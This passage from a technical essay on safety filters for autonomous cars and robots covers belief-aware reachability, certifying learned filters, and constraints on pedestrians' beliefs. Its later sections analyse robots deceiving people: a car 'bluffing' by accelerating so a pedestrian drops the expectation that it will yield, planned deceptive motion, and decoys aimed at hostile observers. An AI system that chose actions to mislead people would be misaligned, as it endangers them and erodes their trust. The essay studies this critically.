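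When the hypothesis did not hold, the belief-aware policy lost its safety advantage over the contingency planner. Its failure rate was 3.3 per cent, against the planner's 3.7, and the difference could easily be chance. The robust policy still had no failures, because its guarantee never depended on the car's belief. Not relying on the inference added a second and a half to each encounter.

### The curse of dimensionality

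A computer usually solves the equation on a grid, storing a value of V for every combination of the state variables. With 50 points for each variable, five variables need about 312 million values, or 1.25 gigabytes at four bytes each. Seven variables need 3.1 terabytes. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Hu and colleagues consider grids intractable beyond about five continuous variables, and Hu later put the practical limit at seven.

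Beliefs use up these dimensions quickly. A belief over N hypotheses adds N − 1 dimensions, because the last probability is one minus the sum of the others. Two types of person add one dimension, and nine possible destinations add eight. The larger version of the crossing example includes both beliefs and seven physical variables. It has 18 dimensions rather than 16 because the software stores all 11 probabilities, including the two it could calculate from the rest. A grid with 50 points per variable would need about 4 × 10³⁰ values.

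### Learned approximations

For the 18-dimensional version, Hu and colleagues replaced the grid with three neural networks. Two were trained against each other in simulation, one driving the car and the other controlling the person, while the third learned to estimate V. Whenever the simulated person chose an action outside Û(z), the simulator replaced it with one inside. The networks only approximate the solution, so the proof of safety no longer applies.

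Hu and colleagues tested the learned policies against several kinds of simulated person, with 1,000 trials for each.

| Simulated person | Failures, robust policy | Failures, belief-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that obeys the inference hypothesis | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| The same adversary, free to break it | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Someone walking imperfectly towards a goal | 5.2% | 0.5% |

An exact robust policy would never fail from a state in its safe set, so the failures in the first column suggest how much the approximation reduces safety. The robust policy also failed less often when the adversary had more freedom, so this adversary can't have been the worst possible opponent for it. The most worrying result for the belief-aware policy is in the second row, where it failed more than four times as often as the robust policy once the person could break the hypothesis.

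Against the first adversary, the belief-aware car finished safely within ten seconds in 94.1 per cent of trials and the robust car in 15.4 per cent. Hu later reported higher completion rates for what appear to be the same trials, probably because those rates include trials that ended in a crash.

The approach can work with much larger beliefs. Hu and colleagues also used a trajectory predictor that describes another driver's possible future with 64 weighted guesses, which gave a 200-dimensional state. But they tested this version at only one intersection.

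Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, made the range of human actions depend on the robot's plan as well. In their 39-dimensional simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reached for objects on the same table. The robot could reach for a bottle, expecting the person to then choose a mug. With this method, the robot took 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 for a robust policy, and collided in 1.9 per cent of trials, compared with 1.4. When the simulated person went for whatever the robot seemed to want, collisions rose to 3.8 per cent. Training took 61 hours, compared with about 5 for the robust policy.

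Another way to avoid the grid is DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the value equation at randomly chosen points. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, use it for a belief about position. Their state includes the robot's estimate of where something is and how uncertain that estimate is. On a slice of one problem that they could also solve on a grid, the overlap between the learned and grid-based unsafe sets was 92 to 95 per cent of their combined area. The two sets are close, but a car could still be in a state that only one of them includes.

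In 2,000 simulated flights past an obstacle, a quadrotor whose filter treated its position estimate as exact collided 70.8 per cent of the time. When the filter included the estimate's uncertainty in its state and used a wide safety margin, the quadrotor never collided. A large enough fixed margin also prevented every collision, but kept the quadrotor further from the obstacle than necessary. Again, the benefit of including the belief was mostly that the robot could be less cautious.

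Paudel and Borquez guarantee safety with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent at each moment, provided the value function is right and the position errors follow the assumed distribution. The guarantee is weaker for a whole trip, because the chance of at least one failure over ten separate moments could be as high as 11 per cent. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) extends barrier functions for beliefs from guarantees at each moment to a guarantee over a whole mission.

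### Certifying a learned filter

If nobody can prove that a learned filter is right, engineers can still test it and put a limit on how often it fails. Hu does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of results into a guarantee about new cases from the same source. The software draws N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulates each encounter for ten seconds and counts the failures, k. The certified failure rate is a number p that satisfies:

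Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. (This β is not the one that measured a driver's consistency.) The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were p. If that chance is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than p. Hu set β at 0.00001, so the chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong is at most 1 in 100,000. Even with no failures in 20,000 trials, the method could certify a safety level of only about 99.94 per cent.

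When Hu applied this to the 18-dimensional crossing example, 438 of 20,000 trials failed, or 2.2 per cent. The certified safety level was 97.34 per cent. Requiring a higher V, which shrinks the safe set, raised that level to 98.7 per cent at the strictest setting for which Hu gives a figure. But this also rules out many safe states, because most of the failures came from wrong inferences about the person and not from the filter's estimate of V.

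Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict from the starting state whether the car's inference would be correct. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of states. The car uses the belief-aware filter only if the classifier accepts the starting state. Otherwise, it hands control back to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter. In 20,000 trials from accepted states, failures fell to 107 and the certified safety level rose to 99.21 per cent. The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

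Rejecting about one state in 20 brings a clear improvement. But the certificate still allows a failure in one encounter out of 127, which would be intolerable on a real street. Ordinary pedestrians would probably cause far fewer failures than the simulated adversary, but the certificate doesn't bound their failure rate, because it applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. A different adversary could also cause more failures, and β accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not for errors in the model of people.

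The method also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change the distribution of encounters. Hu acknowledges that this assumption may fail when the filter's interventions strongly influence what people do. For example, a filter that makes a car brake more often could change how pedestrians behave around it, and the certificate would then apply to encounters that no longer happen.

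### When the belief is the person's

*Human-AI Safety* gives a general model of interaction that includes the person's beliefs and intentions in the state. These change with what the person observes and what both sides do, and the machine can't see them. The value equation can still be written for such a state, but it would be hard to use in a filter.

In the Deception Game, the car knows w exactly, even when w is wrong about the person, but it would have to estimate a pedestrian's belief and include its own uncertainty in the state. Even with 11 candidate beliefs, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, a probability for each adds 10 dimensions, which is already too many for a grid before counting positions or speeds.

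The car's own learning rule is also a program that engineers can run inside the safety calculation, but they have to guess how a pedestrian updates their belief. If the pedestrian was looking at a phone when the car slowed, the calculation uses a belief the pedestrian does not hold, and a non-negative V does not guarantee safety. A filter could guard against a range of possible updates, much as Paudel and Borquez treat unexpected measurements as an adversary's moves, but this would bring back some of the caution that including the belief was meant to remove.

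In the Deception Game, the car's actions affect the car's belief only by changing what the person does. But a pedestrian's belief about the car responds directly to the car's motion, so every action the car chose would also give the pedestrian evidence. The simulation by Pandya and colleagues includes such a person, who uses Bayes' rule to infer which object the robot wants and may switch to another. However, the robot's state includes only its predictions of the person's movements, not the person's belief.

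At the crosswalk, a filter that checks only positions and speeds would normally treat slowing down as safer, because a slower car needs less room to stop. If the state also includes the pedestrian's belief, slowing for the bend could lower V. It might raise an undecided pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will stop from 50 to 60 per cent, making them more likely to step in front of it while it is still moving.

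## Placing a limit on the human's belief

If slowing for a bend can lead a pedestrian to step into the road, an obvious remedy is to stop the car from slowing in ways that mislead people. Engineers could write this as a belief constraint, which requires the human's belief about the robot to stay within stated bounds, and have the safety filter enforce it along with its distance limits. The wording of the constraint matters because some versions would forbid mistaken beliefs that harm no one.

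### Three ways to write it

The simplest version is a plan floor, a minimum for the probability that the person gives to the robot's true plan:

b(g*) ≥ p_min

Here b(g) is the probability the person assigns to plan g, and g* is the plan the robot is following. If p_min is 0.7, a car that is going to drive on must keep the pedestrian at least 70 per cent sure that it will.

Engineers could instead compare motions, and set a motion ceiling on how far the planned motion departs from the one the person expects:

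Σ_g b(g) · D(ξ_g, ξ*) ≤ d_max

ξ_g is the motion the person would expect under plan g, and ξ* is the motion the robot has planned. D is a measure of the difference, for example the gap between the two positions after two seconds. A car that drives on at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, while one that brakes evenly to stop at a crosswalk 30 metres away covers 16.7. If the car is going to drive on, a pedestrian who is 90 per cent sure it will stop is wrong by 3 metres on average. Explicable planners of the kind that Sreedharan and colleagues describe only weigh this difference against the plan's cost, whereas a ceiling would rule out a large surprise altogether.

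An action limit leaves the belief itself alone and looks at what the belief makes the person likely to do:

A(b, x) = all actions u for which P(u | b, x) ≥ ε

max_a min_u V(f(x, a, u)) ≥ 0,  with u in A(b, x)

As before, x is the physical state, a is the robot's action, u is the person's action and V is the safety value. The robot must have at least one action that keeps everyone safe whichever likely action the person takes. Hu uses the same kind of threshold to drop actions that only an unlikely type of person would take. The probabilities here come from the person's belief about the car, rather than being the car's belief about the person as in Hu. V must also account for how the person's belief will change, which adds dimensions to the state.

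The table applies the three versions to invented cases. The floor is 70 per cent, the ceiling is 1 metre and ε is 5 per cent. The car is moving at 10 metres per second and needs 8.3 metres to stop in an emergency.

| Case | Plan floor | Motion ceiling | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car, 30 m away, is stopping. The pedestrian is 90% sure it will drive on, and waits. | Broken | Broken | Met |
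| The car will turn left at the next junction. The pedestrian is sure it will turn right, and waits. | Broken | Met | Met |
| The car, 30 m away, will drive on. The pedestrian is 90% sure it will stop. | Broken | Broken | Met |
| The same, but the car is 7 m away. | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The car, 7 m away, will drive on. A pedestrian in a hurry gives a stop only a 25% chance, but may go anyway. | Met | Broken | Broken |

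In the top row, the pedestrian's mistake delays them by a few seconds. The plan floor and the motion ceiling forbid it because they measure the size of the error, not its consequences. To satisfy them, the car would have to correct a belief that is keeping the pedestrian on the kerb.

The action limit also depends on how far away the car is. At 30 metres, the filter treats a false belief that the car will stop as harmless, because the car can still stop for someone who acts on that belief. At 7 metres, the car can't stop in time, and it can't get past before a pedestrian half a second away reaches its path. The last row shows the opposite fault in the plan floor, which permits a dangerous situation because the pedestrian's belief is mostly right.

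The action limit is the version worth having, but it is also the hardest to build. All three limits need an estimate of what the person believes, and the action limit also needs a measure of how people with that belief behave.

### A car that plans to pass

An invented example shows what a belief constraint would do inside a filter. It uses a plan floor because the arithmetic is easy.

Suppose a pedestrian's belief that the car will yield depends only on how hard the car brakes. It is convenient to measure this belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the car will yield divided by the chance that it won't. Log-odds of zero mean 50 per cent, and −1.5 means 18 per cent. Every half-second, the log-odds L change by:

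ΔL = 0.5 × braking − 0.3

If the car holds its speed, the pedestrian gradually becomes convinced that it won't yield, but if it brakes at 0.6 m/s², the pedestrian's belief doesn't change.

The car plans to pass, so a floor of 70 per cent on its true plan is the same as a ceiling of 30 per cent on the belief that it will yield. In log-odds, 30 per cent is −0.85. The barrier function is the distance left below that ceiling:

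h = −0.85 − L

The pedestrian's log-odds L are now −1.5, so h is 0.65. The filter lets h fall by no more than half in each step, so L can rise by at most 0.33 in the next half-second. This caps the braking at about 1.25 m/s². In general the cap is 0.6 + h, so it tightens as the belief approaches the ceiling.

A car slowing for the bend at 1 m/s² would stay within the cap for one second. For the next half-second, the cap would be 0.85. To take the bend at the right speed, the car would have to start slowing earlier, or brake so gently that the pedestrian never forms a wrong belief about what it will do.

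Real pedestrians may be harder to persuade. In the model by Amann and colleagues, the pedestrian looks at the car only about once a second and can miss a short burst of braking. With the weights from their simulations, a pedestrian who sees a car 15 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second has a 3.6 per cent chance per look of stepping out if the car holds its speed, and a 6.7 per cent chance if it is braking evenly to a stop. If ε were 5 per cent per look, the filter would have to treat a step into the road as likely once the braking passed about 1.8 m/s².

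The formula behind that number doesn't include belief, which suggests that a crude action limit could do without it too. But Amann and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they use the crossing probability only as a penalty to weigh against comfort and travel time. At 30 metres, their planner rejected strong, brief braking as the worst option because it was uncomfortable and left the pedestrian's reaction unclear.

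### Which limit gives way

Suppose the car in the invented example is 15 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 10 metres per second, when the pedestrian leans towards the road. The physical filter now requires a stop, which takes constant braking of 3.3 m/s², but the belief constraint allows at most 1.25 m/s².

If the belief constraint took priority, the car would limit its braking to 1.25 m/s², then 0.93, then 0.76, so that the pedestrian wouldn't wrongly believe it was going to stop. It would reach the crosswalk at 8.4 m/s, about 30 km/h, and hit the pedestrian.

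The conflict disappears if the car actually yields. After half a second of braking at 3.3 m/s², the pedestrian's belief that it will yield rises from 18 to 47 per cent, and after a second it reaches 77 per cent. That belief is now true, and the ceiling no longer applies because the car no longer plans to pass.

The physical limit therefore has to take priority. In a filter that solves an optimisation problem at each step, engineers can arrange this with a slack variable, *s*, which measures how far the filter breaks the belief constraint:

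minimise (braking − planned braking)² + λs²

subject to the physical barrier condition, h(next) ≥ 0.5 · h(now) − s, and s ≥ 0

A high λ heavily penalizes violations of the belief constraint, but no value of λ can make the filter violate the physical condition. That condition may still be impossible to meet, because a non-negative barrier doesn't by itself ensure that a robot with limited controls has an action that satisfies the condition (*OcclusionCBF*, 2026). Adding a second barrier on the same brake pedal can only reduce the available actions.

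Slack alone could also let the car mislead the pedestrian and then drive on. If the pedestrian leans back after the car has braked at 2.5 m/s² for half a second, the physical filter no longer requires the car to brake. The car then drives on, even though its braking has just raised the pedestrian's false belief from 18 to 37 per cent.

Whenever the physical limit forces the car to break the belief constraint, the car should probably change its plan and finish the stop. If it abandoned the stop after braking at 3.3 m/s² for one second, it would be 6.7 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 6.7 metres per second. When it arrived a second later, the pedestrian would still think it 65 per cent likely to yield. Bringing that below 30 per cent at a constant speed would take 3.5 seconds. In practice, then, the constraint would serve less to limit braking than to commit the car to yielding once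 it had started to look as if it would.

The commitment doesn't help if a lorry close behind makes stopping dangerous. The car then can't make the belief true, so it has to keep the belief under the cap from the start.

### What existing filters limit

As of December 2026, no published filter appears to limit a person's belief about the robot directly, though some have names that suggest they do. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a barrier on the robot's own belief about how many moving objects are nearby and where they are. They tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot underwater.

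Other filters use a forecast of what the person will do. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) builds its barrier on the robot's prediction of the person's actions and assumes that the resulting error is bounded. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the path of a worker's hand and adjusts the robot's safety margin according to the forecast's uncertainty. If a worker reaches forward because they have misread the robot, such a filter may predict the reach, but it cannot identify the robot's last movement as the cause.

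Most work that models the person's belief about the robot is on planners. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a simulated car changes lanes repeatedly near a human driver and tracks how defensive the driver thinks it is, because drivers who expect it to give way push in more. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a general framework in which the observer's belief counts towards the score that the planner maximises. Such a planner can give up some clarity for a shorter trip, which a constraint on the observer's belief would prevent.

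The filter closest to an action limit is an older one, from *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021). The paper assumes that people choose the action with the best worst-case outcome but consider only the robot actions they anticipate. An accident can then happen because the person failed to take a safe action or because the robot did something the person hadn't anticipated.

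The designers pick a backup action they believe everyone expects from the robot, such as braking gradually without changing direction. They also list evasive actions for the person, such as all those that slow the person by at least a certain rate, and assume that people will take one of them when they have to. Before each move, the filter checks whether the robot's backup action and the person's evasive actions could still bring both safely to a stop. If not, the robot takes its backup action at once. Inala and colleagues tested this in simulated driving, partly with real people controlling the other car from a keyboard.

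The guarantee depends explicitly on what people expect of the robot. But the designers fix that expectation in advance, and the filter doesn't check whether the person on the road shares it. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian anticipates braking well enough but doesn't anticipate that the car will drive on.

### A barrier on an observer's belief

The closest existing mathematics comes from work on privacy, the reverse of legibility. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, study an agent that has to reach a destination without letting an observer work out where it is going. This also requires a controller that keeps someone else's belief within bounds.

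The observer in their model is a program that stores 2,000 weighted guesses about the position and size of the agent's goal and the time of arrival. Each time it measures the agent's position, it updates the weights with Bayes' rule. The barrier function is the distance between the observer's estimate and the truth, minus a required minimum. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

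Because the measurements are noisy, the same action can change the observer's belief by different amounts. The condition on each step is therefore a matter of probability:

P[ h(next) ≥ α · h(now) ] ≥ 1 − δ

α is the share of the margin that has to survive the step, which was one half in the braking example. δ is the largest acceptable chance of failure in that step. If the condition holds at every step taken from inside the safe set, the chance of staying inside for N steps is at least:

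(1 − δ)^N

Small chances of failure at each step add up quickly. If δ is 1 per cent, the guarantee over 20 half-second steps is only 82 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent over the same ten seconds, δ can be no more than about 0.05 per cent, or one failure in 2,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable control exists whenever the margin is above a certain level, which must exceed the largest drop likely in one step. But a step that starts just above that level can end below it, where the theorem no longer applies, so the theorem alone doesn't establish the guarantee over many steps.

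Their agent must also stay within a set distance of a reference path. To see whether it can meet both requirements, they treat each control as a blend of one that follows the path and one that protects privacy, with a weight between 0 and 1 on privacy. The path requirement sets an upper limit on the weight, and the privacy requirement may set a lower one. Any weight between the two limits satisfies both requirements, but if the lower limit is above the upper, no blend does, and the designers have to decide which requirement to break. The car 15 metres from the crosswalk faced the same conflict, because its belief constraint allowed at most 1.25 m/s² of braking and its physical limit required at least 3.3 m/s².

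The researchers simulated both choices.

| Requirement with priority | Time in breach of the belief limit | Time outside the path limit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Path | 8.2% | 0% |

Giving the path limit priority removed every breach of it and added only 1.2 percentage points to the breaches of the belief limit. This is mildly encouraging for a car that puts its physical limits first, but the result comes from one simulated task in which the agent, unlike a car, can move at any speed in any direction. The agent also breached the belief limit fairly often under either policy. The paper describes the one run it illustrates as meeting a 5 per cent target, although the agent was in breach for 6.5 per cent of the time.

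### Turning the inequality round

Kulkarni and colleagues can reverse the inequality in their planner without changing the search, because the software tries plans until one passes the test. A barrier function is much harder to reverse.

A floor on a person's belief in the robot's true plan may be broken before the robot has moved, because a newcomer knows little about what the robot is going to do. A privacy barrier doesn't have this difficulty, because an observer who has seen nothing knows little about the agent's goal, so the belief begins inside the safe set and only has to stay there. With a floor, the robot may first have to bring the belief into the safe set, and do so before the person acts. Proving that it can would take a result about how fast the observer's belief approaches the truth, and Wang and colleagues list the convergence rate of their observer model as an open question.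 The braking example avoided the problem because the pedestrian's belief happened to start at 18 per cent, under the ceiling.

A ceiling on the divergence also requires an upper bound, a number that is never smaller than the true value. Wang and colleagues use a lower bound, which works for enforcing a minimum because the true value is above the minimum whenever the bound is. Their paper also derives an upper bound, but only to show that the divergence can't grow without limit, and this bound is too loose to make a good ceiling. Suppose an observer gives 99 per cent to the right goal and 1 per cent to a goal 50 metres away, and the model treats each guess as accurate to about a metre. The true divergence is about 0.01, which is close to perfect knowledge, but the upper bound is 12.5.

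The same issue arises in *Information Control Barrier Functions* by Gessow, Thorne and Lopez (2024), which deals with robots that lose track of their own position. The barrier keeps the information in the robot's measurements above a floor, and the researchers note that a ceiling on the same quantity could help a robot avoid detection. A barrier function has to be smooth, so they replace the information measure with a smooth one that is slightly smaller. Keeping this smaller measure above the floor keeps the original above it too, but a ceiling would need a replacement that is slightly larger than the original.

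A legibility barrier requires the observer to learn at least a certain amount, so the proof would also have to show that the robot always has an informative action available. For a privacy barrier, it can be enough to limit how much the observer learns in each step.

### When the person looks away

When a pedestrian is looking down at a phone, the car can't change their belief by braking. Control engineers normally assume that the control input directly affects how fast the barrier function changes, and *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) states this as the condition that makes a barrier enforceable. In the braking example, the 0.5 in the formula determines how much braking changes the pedestrian's belief. For someone who isn't watching, both the 0.5 and the 0.3 by which the log-odds fall when the car holds its speed become zero.

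If the pedestrian's belief that the car will yield was 40 per cent when they looked down, h is −0.44. The rule requires the car to bring h at least halfway back to zero in the next half-second, which it cannot do by braking or accelerating. If the belief was 18 per cent, the car meets the rule whatever it does, at least until the pedestrian looks up and sees that the car has slowed to half its speed.

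It is worse if the software wrongly assumes that the pedestrian is still watching. Suppose the pedestrian looks down when they think there is a 47 per cent chance that the car will stop. The car holds its speed, and the software lowers its estimate of the pedestrian's belief by 0.3 every half-second. After a second and a half, the estimate is 26 per cent, which is under the ceiling, so the filter lets the car go ahead, although the pedestrian still thinks the car is about as likely as not to stop.

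An attentive pedestrian can also differ from the observer model. If a visitor's log-odds respond twice as strongly to braking as the model assumes, braking at the permitted 1.25 m/s² raises their belief from 18 to 37 per cent in a single step. The filter could allow for such people by assuming the stronger response, which halves the braking cap to 0.63 m/s². If their current belief might also be as high as 27 per cent, the cap falls to 0.38 m/s².

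When uncertainty is high, an ordinary safety filter brakes more, whereas a belief constraint allows fewer actions. If a car's estimate of what a pedestrian believes is very uncertain, the car can only yield or drive past almost without slowing, and driving past is dangerous if the pedestrian might step out anyway.

Using a range of possible beliefs is still safer than using a single estimate, and methods exist for calculating that range. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimated how much drivers trusted an automated car, how risky they thought the drive was and how hard they were working mentally. They assumed that each person's unexplained variation stays within fixed limits, and calculated the set of states consistent with the driver's actions. A filter could then require the belief constraint to hold for every state in the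 set.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the estimates with 20 people in a driving simulator. For about 80 per cent of participants, the estimates were consistent with at least 75 per cent of the test data. That is respectable for a first attempt at measuring people's mental states, but a set that misses the truth a quarter of the time can't support a guarantee. The drivers also rated their trust, perceived risk and workload whenever the car stopped at certain junctions, which a car can't ask pedestrians to do. Jeevanandam and Jain did not use the estimates to control a car, which they leave for future work.

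A proof that the belief stays below 30 per cent therefore applies to the observer model, and to a real person only if the model fits them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent uses the modelled observer as a stand-in, and they don't address how it would find out or check what a real observer believes.

### Falling back to the worst case

When the car can't influence a pedestrian's belief, or can't estimate it, the filter should stop relying on that belief. It can do this by replacing the set of likely actions with everything the person could physically do. Hu includes a similar step for the car's own beliefs. When a classifier predicts that the car's inference will fail, a more conservative filter takes over, if one is available. Hu runs this check at the start of an encounter but notes that the car could repeat it during the encounter. A belief constraint would need the repeated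 check because people can look down at any moment.

A robot can detect some of these moments. Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, trained a classifier to recognise phone users from their posture, mainly the raised forearm and lowered head. It correctly classified 95 per cent of 61 test images and mistook roughly one in 20 distracted people for attentive ones. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which class was which, but the miss rate is similar either way. Their self-driving wheelchair then kept a margin of 0.5 metres around the predicted path of a distracted person and 0.3 metres around that of an attentive one.

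Twelve students walked towards the robot in a corridor, sometimes while texting. They rated the attention-aware version as smoother and more predictable than one that used a 0.5-metre margin for everybody. The attention-aware version's margin was never wider than 0.5 metres, so the result is evidence that people like selective caution, not that it protects them better. Eight of the 12 also said they noticed the attention-aware version most while using their phones, so phone users are sometimes aware of what a robot is doing.

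On a busy street, a car with a belief constraint might spend most of its time using the fallback, driving as if it had no belief constraint. Tadano and colleagues cite observational studies in which 12 to 45 per cent of pedestrians in public places were distracted. At those rates, if four people stand at a kerb and each is distracted independently of the others, the chance that at least one is distracted is between 40 and 91 per cent.

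The car must also be able to switch to the worst-case filter in time. If the pedestrian looks down when the car is 7 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second, that filter has no safe action left. If people could look down and step out at the same instant, the car would always have to satisfy the worst-case filter, passing every kerb at 6 metres per second, and estimating people's beliefs would have no benefit.

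The estimate is useful because beliefs last for a while. Someone who has just seen a car coming and looks down at a phone still believes that it is coming. If this keeps them on the kerb for at least a third of a second, a car within 8.3 metres can get past and one further away can stop in time. Any delay in the car noticing that they have looked down adds to the time they need to stay there. The wheelchair updated its predictions about three times a second, so a car with the same software could take another third of a second to react. Researchers could measure how long people stay put after looking down without finding out what they believe.

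## When the robot changes what people believe

A belief constraint can lead a car's software to act in order to change what a pedestrian thinks. One objection is that keeping people's beliefs within bounds amounts to managing people. The objection has some force, because the filter treats a person's belief much as it treats the distance to a parked van, as a number to keep within a limit. But hardly anyone minds a driver who brakes early so that people can see the car is stopping, so the objection must apply to only some ways of changing a belief.

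### Informing, persuading and deceiving

A robot informs people when it makes their beliefs about it more accurate and leaves them to decide what to do. For example, a car that is going to stop at a crosswalk might brake early. A robot persuades people when it pushes them towards a particular action, as when a delivery robot beeps more and more insistently until people clear the pavement. It deceives them when it acts in order to give them a false belief. A robot arm could do this by heading for the blue cup until the person settles for the red one, then taking the red one.

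The car that slows for the bend also gives the pedestrian a false belief, but only as a side effect. The difference is whether the system chose the action because it misleads. This can happen without any designer intending it, because if software searches for whatever action keeps people out of the road, and a misleading action works best, the search will find it.

### A bluff that passes the test

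The action limit is the belief constraint most vulnerable to this problem, because it depends only on what a person is likely to do. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian thinks it is 50 per cent likely to yield. Suppose also that the pedestrian's chance of stepping out is one fifth of that belief, or 10 per cent, and that the filter guards against any action with at least a 5 per cent chance. The pedestrian's belief changes as in the earlier braking example, with acceleration counted as negative braking.

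If the car holds its speed, the chance that the pedestrian steps out is still 7 per cent a second later, when the car is 10 metres away, so the filter has to slow it down. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, the pedestrian's belief that it will yield falls to 21 per cent, and the chance that they step out falls to 4.3 per cent. The filter then stops guarding against a step, and the car drives through. The action limit allowed the acceleration because the car could have stopped at any point during that half-second. But the car now needs 10.1 metres to stop instead of 8.3, which is more dangerous for a child who runs out anyway.

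Designers could add a truthfulness condition, such as the earlier requirement that the pedestrian be at least 70 per cent sure of the car's true plan. This would prevent the crudest bluffs. If the car planned to stop just short of the crosswalk to pick up a passenger, the lunge would leave the pedestrian only 21 per cent sure of that plan, so the filter would forbid the lunge.

If the car does plan to pass, the lunge satisfies the floor, because the pedestrian is now 79 per cent sure that it will drive on. But the pedestrian may also have concluded that the car wouldn't brake for someone who stepped out, though it would brake as hard as it could. The floor doesn't account for this false belief because it covers only two plans, stopping and driving on.

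Designers could add a third plan, "drive on, but brake for anyone who steps out", and require that people believe the car will follow it. But people who are sure a car will brake for them have more reason to step in front of it, so the truthfulness condition would work against the action limit. The car could satisfy both by going slowly enough to stop for anyone who stepped out, but then the bluff would be unnecessary.

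A truthfulness condition also allows a robot to intimidate people with honest signals. A car that really wouldn't brake for people could make this as obvious as possible without violating the condition, and only the physical limit would stop it from driving that way. The condition is still worth having, but it covers only the beliefs that designers thought to list, and it does nothing about persuasion.

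### Motion designed to mislead

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) defines deceptive motion as motion that tricks the observer into believing the robot is not moving towards its actual goal. Planning it needs little new mathematics, because the planner uses the same observer model as a legible planner but makes the true goal look as unlikely as possible. In the earlier example with two goals, swinging out to the left made the observer 93 per cent sure that the robot was heading for the left goal. If the robot had then turned right, the swing would have been deceptive and the trip 28 per cent longer than the direct route.

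The researchers first asked six people and a professional animator how they would make a simple robot deceive someone. In about two thirds of the six people's drawings, the robot exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal. This strategy also scores highest in the model, because it leaves the observer confidently wrong rather than unsure. In a later test, the planner's motions misled people significantly more often than ordinary motion did. But when the robot had to deceive someone repeatedly in a game, the strategy that worked best the first time stopped working.

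Dragan and colleagues also point out that a robot can avoid accidentally deceiving people if it can calculate how deceptive a motion is. A car's software could use this calculation to reject a way of slowing if it makes the car look too much like it is yielding when it is only slowing for the bend.

Designers may also want a robot to inform some people while misleading others. The 2026 planner by Yammanuru and colleagues rates each observer from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). It plans motion that is meant to be clear to friendly observers, while for hostile ones the robot either heads towards a decoy goal first or stays out of sight. When the robot could go around the hostile observer's view, the friendly observer's legibility score rose to 0.540, from 0.438 for a straight line. But when the friendly observer could see everything the hostile one could, the decoy lowered the friendly observer's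 score from 0.442 to 0.369.

These observers are simulated, but the same problem would arise with real pedestrians at a kerb. Two people standing together see the same car, so a movement that deceives one will probably mislead the other.

### What deception does to trust

In the 2015 studies, deceptive motion improved people's impressions of the robot in some ways but could harm their trust in it, especially when they thought the deception was intentional. Some people explained the behaviour away because they didn't believe a robot could deceive on purpose.

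*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a more playful deception. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and then pulling it away. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same and compared it with one that just handed over the cone. They recruited 91 people, analysed data from 90, and had each person try both versions in random order without mentioning deception beforehand.

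The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the type of handover explains once other measured factors are set aside. By convention, a value of 0.14 or more is large.

| Rating | With the tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
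| Transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |

People enjoyed the tricks but trusted the robot less. Making the routine four times as long did not significantly change any of these ratings, so the presence of the tricks seems to matter more than their length. The drop in perceived safety is harder to interpret because the robot was swinging a 55-centimetre rod near people's hands, which could feel less safe even without any deception.

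The participants could also see that the robot was tricking them. A deception that nobody notices wouldn't lower trust ratings, so a company can't use high trust as evidence that its cars don't mislead people. If people found out that cars sometimes bluff, they might no longer believe the cars that really can't stop in time. I expect that to be the greater danger, though no experiment described here has tested it.

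### Influence that happens anyway

In *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Pandya (2025) argues that robots should be aware of their influence on people and can use it to make interactions safer and more efficient. Pandya starts from social media recommender systems, whose influence has sometimes fed polarisation and conspiracy theories. In the robot work behind the thesis, Pandya and colleagues note that influence underlies many interactions, intended or not. For example, when one person takes a bottle, the other has to choose a different one.

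This is a good argument for modelling how a robot influences people, but a weaker one for using that influence, because a designer could instead use the same model to look for the action that disturbs people least.

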